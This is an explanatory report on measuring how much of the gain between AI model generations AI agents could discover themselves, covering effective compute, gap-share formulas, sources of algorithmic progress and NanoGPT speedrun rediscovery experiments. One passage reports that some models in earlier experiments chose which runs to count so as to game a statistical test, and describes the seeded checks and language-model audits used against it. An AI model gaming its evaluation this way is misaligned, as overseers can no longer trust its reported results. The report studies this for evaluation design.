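# How much of the progress between AI model generations AI systems can find themselves, and how to divide the credit with human researchers

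## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Companies that develop AI language models release a new model every few months, and it usually performs better than the last. Part of the gain comes from more computing power. The rest comes from better data, training methods and tuning after the main training run, and until recently people found all of those improvements. AI systems now write code, run experiments and occasionally suggest ideas inside the companies that build them. This raises the questions of how much of any such gain an AI could have found on its own, and how much of the actual discovery counts as the AI's work rather than people's.

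Forecasters and laboratories want the answers because they bear on whether AI progress will speed itself up, with each model finding the improvements that make the next one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the present speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) within a year. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tied one of its risk thresholds to the speed-up that AI causes. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), explained that the pace of progress sets how fast the risks grow, and conceded that AI's effect on the pace of progress is hard to state exactly.

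### One model and its successor

In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, two months after GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes the new model as the company's frontier model for the hardest projects. According to OpenAI figures reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments, at less than a third of the cost.

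Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs over many steps, did a good part of the practical work at OpenAI in those months. The company described their use in its 18 November report, *Research acceleration* (2026). According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), agents did 5.7 working days of work per researcher each calendar day, eleven times as much as in May.

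OpenAI also asked its researchers where the ideas had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, researchers on the main training run credited every core idea to a person and said the models had helped implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, however, they described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with spotting key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but only began to work well after Codex suggested a modification. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named, for both models. These are recollections given to an employer that sells Codex, but they are much more informative than a count of code.

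Anthropic publishes such a count. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase as of May 2026. *Anthropic's filing puts self-building AI at the threshold* (Linford, 2026) gives a later figure of over 90% of new code, from the company's amended prospectus. Even if the share at OpenAI were just as high, it would not show what the agents could have found alone, because the number of lines is the same whether an agent conceived a change or typed up one that a researcher had already worked out.

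It also wouldn't settle what share of the gain the agents caused. One changed line in a training script can matter more than ten thousand lines of a monitoring dashboard. People would also have written some of the code themselves, only later, and the AI's contribution is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

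What an AI could find alone and what it did contribute are separate quantities. An AI can contribute a great deal to progress without being able to make much of it alone. METR, a nonprofit that measures the capabilities of AI systems, came close to finding this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to the use of AI, with wide uncertainty, while staff told its investigators that research there still advanced mainly with AI as an assistant and seldom through fully autonomous contributions. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Conversely, an AI may be able to find an improvement that people happened to find first. People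 then deserve all the credit for the discovery, even though the AI could have made it too.

Credit for the Codex modification is hard to divide for a different reason. Without the researcher there would be no idea, and without Codex the idea would not work well. Removing either one would lose most of the gain, so if each is credited with that loss, the credits add up to more than the whole gain. Shapley credit is one rule for splitting joint results. It averages what each contributor adds over every order in which they could have joined.

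### Four things that "the AI found it" can mean

Any improvement to a model takes at least four pieces of work: proposing the idea, choosing it over other ideas that could have used the same computing time, running the experiments, and judging whether the result is real and worth building on. "The AI found it" can refer to any of these, and current systems are much better at some than at others.

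Agents have advanced furthest in carrying out work, though their success there is still uneven. Infobae reports OpenAI's estimates of how often agents completed a job autonomously: 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve a finished model to users.

Proposing ideas seems to have become easy. Anthropic describes a surge of new ideas and initiatives among employees who work with its strongest models, far more than the company can pursue. If that is right, the scarce skill is choosing among ideas, and a long list of AI-generated proposals is weak evidence that the AI could have picked out the few that mattered.

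Anthropic has tried to directly measure how well models choose the next step in research. Its staff picked 129 moments from real research sessions where the researcher had made a poor choice and gone on a detour. They showed Claude models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, the best model in the test, won 64% of the time, but the selection of poor human choices favoured the models. On another 127 moments, where the researcher's choice had been strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. A model with these results would catch some of a researcher's mistakes but, if left in charge, would also discard many good decisions.

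Judging is the easiest of the four to overlook, because a successful experiment seems to need no further judgement. But many changes that look good at small scale fail at large scale, according to Alex Paino, a researcher who helped to train GPT-4.5. He is cited in *Gradient Updates*, a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Somebody therefore has to decide which small result deserves an expensive run. In September 2026, people at OpenAI still set the priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale a system up, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026).

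Real projects mix the roles. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and, before the agents began, did the most consequential part of the judging by writing the scoring rubric. The agents chose what to try next, proposed the hypotheses, and designed and ran every experiment.

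Labels for automation tend to obscure who supplied the idea. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" here means Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. The person who wrote the prompt may have supplied the idea.

The start-up Recursive makes the boldest claim to all four roles, in describing its coding model Flint. Infobae's *Una startup liberó un modelo de IA* (2026) reports the company's claim that its internal system, Eureka Machine, proposes research ideas, implements them, tests them and decides what to try next without constant supervision. Both this description and the benchmark scores come from the company.

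### The vocabulary of training

A language model learns in two stages. In pretraining, a program goes through an enormous quantity of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Post-training then turns this predictor into a usable assistant or agent, for instance by rewarding it for good answers.

The standard measure of pretraining is validation loss, the model's average prediction error on text it was not trained on. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, so lower is better. A loss of 3.28 means that the model typically gave the right continuation a probability of about 1 in 27.

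That number is the target in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small GPT-2-type model as fast as possible on a fixed machine with eight graphics processors. Entrants cut the time from 45 minutes in June 2024 to under 3 minutes in May 2025. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) turned the competition into a test for AI. They call the system being tested a research agent, meaning a language model together with the program that lets it write code, run it, read the results and try again.

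Researchers use an ablation to learn what one component of a training method contributes. They remove that component, train again, and measure how much worse the result is.

Comparing whole methods takes another idea. A better method reaches the same performance with less computation, and the factor it saves is its compute multiplier. If the old method needs 3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 10²⁴, the multiplier is 3. Effective compute, in the definition that Epoch AI gives, is then

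effective compute = compute multiplier × training compute

or, in words, the computation that the old method would have needed to do as well. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) is an early source of the concept, with an estimate that the effective compute of the largest AI experiments grew 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018, from hardware, spending and better algorithms together. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) applies the same yardstick to pretraining methods alone and finds that the computation needed for a given performance halved roughly every eight months.

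A multiplier quoted without the amount of compute is incomplete, because it can change with scale. In one comparison that Epoch AI cites, the Transformer, the design behind current language models, beat an older design by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ operations and by a factor of 26 at thirty times that amount. A multiplier can also overstate the efficiency of a model that learned from a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capability for 3% of the teacher's training compute, which looks like a multiplier of thirty or more, but that figure leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

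### The gap share

Suppose now that an AI starts from an old training method and tries to catch up with what people have since achieved. Let B be the baseline, the training time (or number of training steps) that the old method needs to reach the target; H the human record for the same target; and A the AI's result. The gap share is

gap share = (B − A) / (B − H)

The score is 0 if the AI improves nothing, 1 if it matches the human record, above 1 if it beats the record, and negative if it makes things worse. Zhao and colleagues use this formula under the name "fraction of speedup recovered". They use each speedrun record as the baseline for the next, which gives 19 tasks, and average the scores.

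The formula doesn't account for which of the four roles the AI filled. Zhao and colleagues gave the agent a hint in some runs, such as pseudocode for the change that people had made, and only the earlier script in others. A score of 0.5 with the pseudocode mostly measures carrying out a change, while the same score without it would also cover proposing and choosing one. The agent doesn't decide what counts as success in either case, because the target loss defines that in advance.

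Gap share can also overstate how much of the progress an AI has made. Over the speedrun's whole history, B is 45 minutes and H is 3. An AI that got down to 24 minutes would have a gap share of 21/42, or 50%, but it would have made training less than twice as fast and would need a further 8-fold speedup to match the record.

The trouble is that training improvements mostly multiply. A change that halves training time saves 22.5 minutes if it comes first and 3 minutes if it comes last, so that the plain formula gives 54% for it in one position and 7% in the other. Logarithms turn products into sums, and the logarithmic gap share

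ln(B/A) / ln(B/H)

gives the same halving 26% wherever it falls. If a record is the product of several independent improvements, their logarithmic shares add up to exactly 1 in any order. The AI that reached 24 minutes scores 23%.

This way of calculating shares has a precedent in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which estimates a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold and attributes a factor of 1,309 to changes whose benefit grows with scale. That factor is 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Dividing 1,309 by 3,360 would instead give 39% and leave 61% for everything else, even though everything else improved efficiency by a factor of only about 2.6. Logarithmic shares are less clear-cut when improvements interact, however, and the paper scaled down the combined multiplier of some of its innovations after experiments on their interactions.

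For any result between the baseline and the record, the plain formula gives a higher share than the logarithmic one, so it makes a partial success look larger. Past the record, the logarithmic share is higher. An AI that halved the record from 3 minutes to 1.5 would score 126% on the logarithmic formula but only 104% on the plain one.

Both depend heavily on what is used as H. In Anthropic's supervision experiment, the agents closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers, given about a week, closed 23%. The upper end of that gap was the performance of the strong model trained on correct answers, which no person had achieved by the method under study. Using the two researchers' result as H instead raises the agents' share to about 420%.

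## What the improvement between generations consists of

A claim that an AI found some share of the progress needs a stated total. In an invented example, a successor model has 12 times the effective compute of its predecessor. The developer used 3 times as much computation, and better training methods and better data each contributed a factor of 2. An AI found one of the method changes, which contributed a factor of 1.3. On a logarithmic scale, the AI found ln 1.3 / ln 2, or 38%, of the gain from methods, but only ln 1.3 / ln 12, or 11%, of the whole gain.

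The extra computation makes up 44% of that whole (ln 3 / ln 12), and the developer bought it, so nobody had to discover it. An AI that found every method and data improvement by itself would therefore account for only 56%. For measuring discovery, it makes more sense to divide by the gain from methods and data together, a factor of 4, which gives this AI 19%.

### How large the total is

Researchers have to infer such factors for real models from whatever developers publish. Epoch AI describes two approaches. In the simpler one, researchers pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it with the least computation in successive years, and measure how quickly that amount of computation fell. In the other, they fit an equation relating performance, computation and release date to data from many models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* took the second approach and estimates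 a gain of about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023.

Both approaches have little data to work with. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and few benchmarks stay useful long enough to compare models many years apart. Including error bars, the published estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Anson Ho, who led the study behind the 22,000 figure, concedes in Epoch AI's newsletter that it treated all laboratories as having equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result badly, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho's own best guess, including post-training, is 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. A 1.3-fold improvement found by an AI would be 38% of a year's software progress at the low end of that range and 7% at the high end.

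The estimate also depends on which models are included. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, fits a line through the most compute-efficient models of 2023 to 2025 and finds a gain of 16-fold to 60-fold a year. A reply to the paper's LessWrong copy attributed most of this gain to the inclusion of Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used enormous amounts of computation to make up for inefficient methods. If that is right, part of the apparent progress comes from the inefficiency of those earlier models.

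*Algorithmic progress in language models* also used Shapley credit to split the improvement in performance. It assigned 60–95% to more computation and training data, and 5–40% to new algorithms.

### Taking the 22,000-fold gain apart

If methods really improved 22,000-fold, it should be possible to name them. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to do this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They ran ablations on a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), replacing newer components with older ones, and expressed each result as a compute multiplier. A newer way of encoding word order had a multiplier of 1.44. Moving the normalisation step, which keeps the network's internal numbers in a stable range, to the front of each block had a multiplier of 1.87. A newer activation function had a multiplier of 1.17, and the choice of learning-rate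 schedule made less than 5% difference.

Together, these ablations explained a gain of less than 10-fold. Other studies suggested gains of about 2-fold from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, about 3-fold from better datasets, and 1.6-fold from better ways of cutting text into pieces. Multiplied together, these gains came to less than 100-fold, and the earlier estimate was at least 290 times as large.

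Multiplying the separate ablation results would also have overstated the gain. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four of the components at once, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, whereas the product of the separate results was 3.43. They attribute the gap to old parts fitting badly into a modern design, much as a Model T engine would run worse in a new car than in a Model T. If an AI had found all four changes, an evaluator who multiplied the separate results would credit it with more than four times the logarithmic gain that the changes delivered together.

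The missing factor turned up when they varied the amount of computation. Before Transformers, the leading language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one piece at a time and carry a running memory forward. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes. In each case the loss, minus a floor of 1.9 that no model can get below, fell as a power of the training compute C:

LSTM: loss − 1.9 ∝ C^(−0.067)

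early Transformer: loss − 1.9 ∝ C^(−0.089)

Because the exponents differ slightly, an LSTM needs computation proportional to C^(0.089/0.067), or about C^1.33, to match a Transformer trained with computation C. The Transformer's compute multiplier therefore grows as C^0.33 without any further invention, slightly more than doubling each time the budget grows tenfold. At 1.3 × 10²² operations, the size of a frontier training run in 2023, the multiplier is about 1,400 according to the fitted curves.

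The other large scale-dependent gain came from correcting how developers split computation between a bigger model and more training text. Under the earlier rule, named after Jared Kaplan, ten times as much computation meant a model about 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as much text. The "Chinchilla" rule of 2022 makes the model about 2.8 times as large and uses 3.5 times as much text. The gap between the two recommendations widens as computation increases, so the gain from using the better rule grows too.

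| Source of the gain, 2012–2023 | Multiplier | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with Transformers (Kaplan rule) | 352 | 72% |
| Moving from the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| Innovations that do not depend on scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| Together | 3,360 | 100% |

The conference abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a higher total, 6,930, with close to 90% of the logarithmic gain depending on scale. The figures in the table come from the revised main text. The scale-dependent share is the more robust result, because halving the total barely changes it.

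The totals depend heavily on extrapolation. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, so the conclusions about frontier models extrapolate across about five powers of ten. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total moved from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860. They also found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, and better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap.

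On the other hand, Gundlach and colleagues may have understated how much depends on scale. They assumed that mixture-of-experts models have a constant 2-fold advantage, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the advantage keeps growing with computation. One study estimates it at 7-fold for 10²² operations, and the other at 20-fold for 10²⁰.

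Scale-dependence also makes the measured rate of progress depend on the baseline. Suppose a developer trains the same modern mixture-of-experts design every year with more computation and changes nothing else. Its methods appear to improve by about 63% a year against an LSTM, but not at all against an ordinary Transformer if the factor of 2 is constant. To measure what an AI contributed to a new model generation, one should therefore compare the new model with the previous generation's recipe at the new generation's budget. Otherwise, the gain credited to new methods will include gains the old methods would have delivered at that budget.

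Forethought uses projections from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to show how much the estimated efficiency gain could depend on computing scale. In these projections, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 if computing budgets grow as they actually did, but only 155-fold if they stay at 10¹⁸ operations. Most of the 155-fold gain still comes from the Transformer.

### Better methods or better data

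Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most of the supposedly algorithmic gain came from better data. As Epoch AI summarises the argument, developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models to do well, and they spend billions on it. Ho also compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If software efficiency rose 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3's software should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, yet the two designs don't look that different.

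Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined old and new training methods with old and new data, using one public recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections from OpenWebText (web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted) to UltraFineWeb, a much larger and more carefully filtered set. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because a model's loss on one text collection is a poor predictor of its loss on another. At 10¹⁹ operations, newer data was worth a factor of 12.0 and newer recipes a factor of 3.7.

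Those two factors multiply to 44, but changing both together produced a gain of only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Patel and Han call the two kinds of improvement mostly independent because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. However, additive effects on scores don't guarantee that the savings in computation multiply. If data and methods each received credit for their separate factor, the credits would total about 140% of the joint gain on the logarithmic scale.

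This doesn't refute the scale-dependence result, because Patel and Han start in 2019, after the move to Transformers, and their largest runs are about a thousand times smaller than a 2023 frontier run. They also warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helps at low compute but eventually hurts as compute increases. Many improvements in methods also made large runs possible by preventing instability or saving memory, and a compute multiplier measured on small models can't capture that benefit.

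Another way to separate methods from data is to compare successive models in the same family. This assumes that a developer's data changes less between its own releases than it differs from a competitor's. Josephson (2025) describes such a comparison across the GPT, BERT, LLaMA and DeepSeek families in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for Epoch AI. He and his colleagues then tested recurring changes on a scaled-down GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three changes that help at any scale together gave a 3.5-fold gain. For changes that help mainly at large scale, chiefly the Transformer and its derivatives, the documented gains were 10-fold to 50-fold or more.

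The assumption about data is the weak point. If Millidge is right that developers improve data most from one release to the next, a comparison within a model family would attribute some of the gains from better data to methods. The larger figures also come from the literature, because the team lacked the resources to test the changes at the scale where they matter.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, reaches a similarly low figure for methods. He estimates that all improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, probably amount to less than a 10-fold gain. As a check, he considers nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks at one six-hundredth of the training cost. He suggests that this 600-fold reduction comes from cheaper hardware (a factor of 6), better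 learning algorithms (5), fitting the software to the hardware (2.5) and better data (8). He chose these factors to show that his account is plausible and did not measure any of them.

Byrnes's estimate conflicts with one from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who in 2025 guessed that efficiency was improving about 4-fold a year and wrote that every frontier company regularly finds new compute multipliers. Byrnes suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, the share of chip capacity it can use drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers then restore it to 60%. The company may record a 1.5-fold improvement in methods, but an outsider who has already counted the added chips would see no further gain, because the chips are used only as well as before. Byrnes admits that he has never trained a language model, whereas Amodei has seen the unpublished improvements. Byrnes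 also raised his estimate from 3–5-fold to 10-fold after readers pointed to techniques he had left out.

Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the computation. One critic objected that this was a large gain in efficiency with no obvious change of algorithm behind it. Byrnes replied that Gopher had trained on far more books. Outsiders sometimes cannot tell whether a gain like this came from unpublished know-how or from better data.

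The split matters for what AI could find because data work may suit AI well. Patel and Han report an observation by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that many past improvements in data look like things an automated researcher could find by filtering the text differently, training a model, and seeing whether it does better. If he is right, a large role for data makes it more likely that AI could have found much of the historical gain.

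### The part from post-training

Post-training is the hardest part to quantify. Patel and Han credit many of the gains of the last two years to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards its successes, but Epoch AI finds too little public information on post-training compute to work out a trend. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to a 10-fold increase in pretraining compute. However, these models also cost much more each time someone uses them.

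Post-training is also hard to separate from the other parts. Millidge counts the success of reinforcement learning as an algorithmic breakthrough, but also substantially as a breakthrough in data, because pretrained models had become good enough to succeed at some tasks and earn a reward to learn from. Forethought infers from this need for early successes that reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, but notes that nobody has measured how its benefit changes with computation. In the 12-fold example, a developer that had also improved its post-training would have to add a fourth factor, which has no agreed measure.

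### What small experiments miss

Tests of AI as a researcher mostly use small training runs, because large ones cost too much to repeat. A small run would still have shown the Transformer's advantage, though as a 6-fold gain instead of one in the hundreds. It could easily have failed to show the benefit of the Chinchilla rule. According to Forethought, that rule and the one it replaced perform about equally well at 10²⁰ operations, and the Chinchilla rule gives a gain of about 10-fold or more only at frontier scale. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, a memory-saving change from 2019. Researchers first tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a constraint, and saw little benefit.

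Researchers can run an experiment at several sizes and extrapolate. Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI takeoff, has argued that this lets them find improvements that depend on scale without constantly running experiments at frontier size. Josephson partly agrees, but replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of top-end processors, far more than most outside researchers can use.

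Suppose that the AI's change in the 12-fold example had shown only a 1.1-fold gain in a small test before showing a 1.3-fold gain in the full run. The AI's share of the methods part would have been 14% based on the test, instead of 38%, and anyone choosing among many candidates might have dropped the change. A low score on a small test can therefore be due as much to the size of the experiments as to the AI's ability.

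A high score has the opposite problem. The human record on a small task, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, contains only improvements that help at that size. An AI that rediscovered every scale-independent innovation in the table above would have matched people on all of them but found only 12% of the logarithmic gain from 2012 to 2023.

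## Tests that ask AI to rediscover known training improvements

A rediscovery test starts an AI from an old training method and measures how much of people's later progress the AI can recover. The NanoGPT speedrun suits this well. Its contestants must reach the same target loss on the same machine, but they may change almost anything else, including the architecture of the 124-million-parameter model, the training schedule and the low-level processor code.

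### A contest with a dated history

Each record is a complete training script, published with its date, training time and a description of what changed. An experimenter can give an AI the script from any point in the history, knowing what people found next and how much time it saved. The dates help the experimenter judge whether the model could have read the answer during training. Checking a result is also quick, because a training run now takes under two minutes.

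METR (2026) classified the 77 NanoGPT speedrun records set between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43. One record introduced Muon, a new optimizer (the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters). Developers have since used Muon in much larger models, such as Kimi K2. Another record came from upgrading a software library. Most of the progress came from less dramatic changes than Muon. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists sixteen separate changes, the largest of which saved an estimated four seconds.

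METR also sorted the records by where the idea came from. Ideas taken directly from a paper or library made training 6.7 times faster, modified versions of existing ideas made it 3.0 times faster, and ideas invented for the speedrun made it 1.6 times faster. On a logarithmic scale, the first group accounts for about 55% of the gain and the third for only 14%. One researcher did the sorting by judgement, with help from Claude Code, so the exact shares are uncertain. Still, an AI could apparently reproduce most of this progress by knowing the literature and applying it well.

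The history leaves out the ideas that failed. One contributor told METR that a record-setting 0.7% improvement took him about 25 hours, 20 of which he spent exploring, mostly without success. An AI that starts from the old script also has to do this kind of searching, unless somebody gives it a hint.

### Reproducing one record at a time

In mid-2025, Zhao and colleagues built their 19 tasks from the first 21 records. Each task covers the step from one record to the next, and they left out the step that was a library upgrade. Agents received either no hint or one or more of three kinds: pseudocode for the change, a prose description of it, and a miniature research paper about it. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, drafted the hints, and the researchers checked and corrected them.

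They tested four models of the time with five ways of organising the search, such as making many independent attempts or repeatedly improving the best attempt so far. Repeating every combination three times took 6,840 runs, each lasting about ten hours on average.

Without hints, no agent averaged a gap share above 20%. The table gives each model's score with hints, using the search method that worked best for that model.

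| Model | Pseudocode | Prose description | Mini-paper | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 43% | 26% | 25% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20% | 10% | 20% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23% | 19% | 24% | 26% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18% | 14% | 34% | 31% |

Even when given an explicit description of the change, the best agent recovered less than half of the speedup. The agents' main difficulty was writing working code. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none. Without a hint it often left the script alone, which scores zero, but its attempts at complicated changes tended to break something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's crashing programs eventually outnumbered its working ones. Extra documentation didn't help either. One record depended on FlexAttention, a software tool that may have been too new to be in two of the models' training data. When Zhao and colleagues supplied instructions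 and examples for it, o3-mini's score on that task fell from 10% to 6%.

The average across tasks also overstates how well the agents would have done on their own over a longer stretch, because each task began with a new, working script that people had written. Zhao and colleagues therefore ran a cumulative version in which o3-mini, with all three hints, had to build each improvement on its own previous code. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup, about 20% of the second, and none of the third.

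These low scores are fairly convincing evidence about those models, because any memory of the published records would have raised the scores. But the models date from early 2025, and researchers have since tested agents that could work for days and run hundreds of experiments.

### Eighteen models without the internet

Prime Intellect, a company that trains models and builds tools for automated research, has run two experiments on another track of the contest. This track fixes the model's architecture and data. Contestants may change only the optimizer, the initial parameters, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each update. The score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target loss. Each step processes one batch of text and updates the parameters once. Running time does not affect the score.

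In the first experiment, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents worked for about two weeks with access to the internet and other contestants' submissions. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps, beating a human record of 2,990, but it relied heavily on those submissions. It found a main component of its solution, a variant of Muon, only because staff had restarted it and it then looked at the latest entries. In one phase, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline.

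The second experiment, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026), removed internet access, so agents could reach nothing outside their sandbox except the service that ran the model. The experiment covered 153 runs with 18 models, and the longest run lasted more than eight days. Each run had its own machine with eight H200 processors. The agent received the contest code, a rulebook, and instructions to reach the target loss in as few steps as possible and never stop to ask for input.

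The agents began with a tuned baseline that needed 3,290 steps. They knew a better method existed but weren't given it. The best result claimed by a human was 2,600 steps, in a submission the contest had not yet accepted.

To claim an improvement, an agent had to train the same recipe eight times, each time with a different fixed seed (a number that determines random choices such as the initial parameters). A checking program then accepted the claim only if the average loss was below 3.27859, slightly stricter than the target of 3.28. The agent couldn't alter the seeds or the checking program.

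The small margin matters because training is noisy. Prime Intellect puts the chance of passing by luck at roughly one in a thousand. If the noise is normally distributed, this implies a standard deviation of about 0.0013 in the loss of a single run. A recipe with a true average loss of exactly 3.28 would then fall below 3.27859 about one time in seven if the agent trained it only once. An agent that ran hundreds of experiments would collect many such false successes. Averaging eight runs makes them rare by reducing the noise by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

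The rule also prevented models from choosing how many runs to count, which some had done in earlier experiments to game the statistical test. This time, another language model audited every run hourly, and Prime Intellect stopped the audits after hundreds of reports showed no cheating.

For most models, Prime Intellect started at least three runs, compared them after about 24 hours and continued the most promising one. The table shows the best result for a selection of models. The logarithmic shares are calculated from the published step counts. Kimi K3 is from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

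| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result (steps) | Gap share | Logarithmic gap share | Length of run (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 80% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 51% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 49% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 37% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 33% | 6.1 |
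| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 7% | 1.1 |

For Fable 5, the plain calculation is

(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 564 / 690 = 81.7%

and the logarithmic one is

ln(3,290 / 2,726) / ln(3,290 / 2,600) = 0.188 / 0.235 = 80%.

The two formulas, one counting steps and the other percentages, nearly agree here because the human record cut the number of steps by a factor of only 1.27.

These runs had very different lengths, so the final scores partly reflect how long Prime Intellect let each model continue. After 24 hours, Fable 5 had closed 41% of the gap and Opus 5 had closed 36%. Fable 5 gained the other half of its final score over the following week. Prime Intellect reports that these two models lead when compared with the others at equal time, equal numbers of experiments or equal amounts of generated text.

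### What separated the models

Prime Intellect found that almost all the models arrived at similar ideas: rescaling the optimizer's updates, limiting the size of parameters and updates, keeping the learning rate high for longer, and averaging the parameters near the end of training. The number of experiments doesn't explain the ranking either. According to Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, GPT-5.6 Sol's best run included 963 experiments and Fable 5's included 811, yet Fable 5 closed more than twice as much of the gap.

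The better models were more careful about noise. Prime Intellect had given the agents a slightly high estimate of it. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agents measured the noise themselves, and these runs cluster near the top of the results. In 42 runs, they also discovered that training the same recipe twice with the same seed gives slightly different losses, because the processors do not perform every calculation in the same order. The rulebook had deliberately left this out.

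That discovery reduces the number of training runs needed to detect a small improvement. Suppose an agent trains two recipes once each, with different seeds. If a single run has a standard deviation of 0.0013, the difference between the two results has a standard deviation of about 0.0018, which would hide a real improvement of 0.001. If both recipes use the same seed, much of the random variation affects both equally and cancels out, and the remaining hardware noise is much smaller. Several models rebuilt their testing procedure to take advantage of this.

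Weaker models rejected ideas too easily. They ruled out whole families of methods after testing a single seed, or treated a crash in their own code as evidence that the idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful change (normalising the rows of each update) because of its own scaling bugs. Stronger models ran borderline ideas on three seeds and saved the full eight-run test for results that seemed likely to pass.

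The models also revisited earlier decisions. Opus 5 reached its best result yet by retuning an optimizer setting it had already tried under an earlier recipe. Kimi K3 removed two mechanisms that had produced its previous best, after a new form of normalisation made them useless. When Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that each hurt alone but helped together. One late retest saved Fable 5 31 steps, or about 4.5% of the gap.

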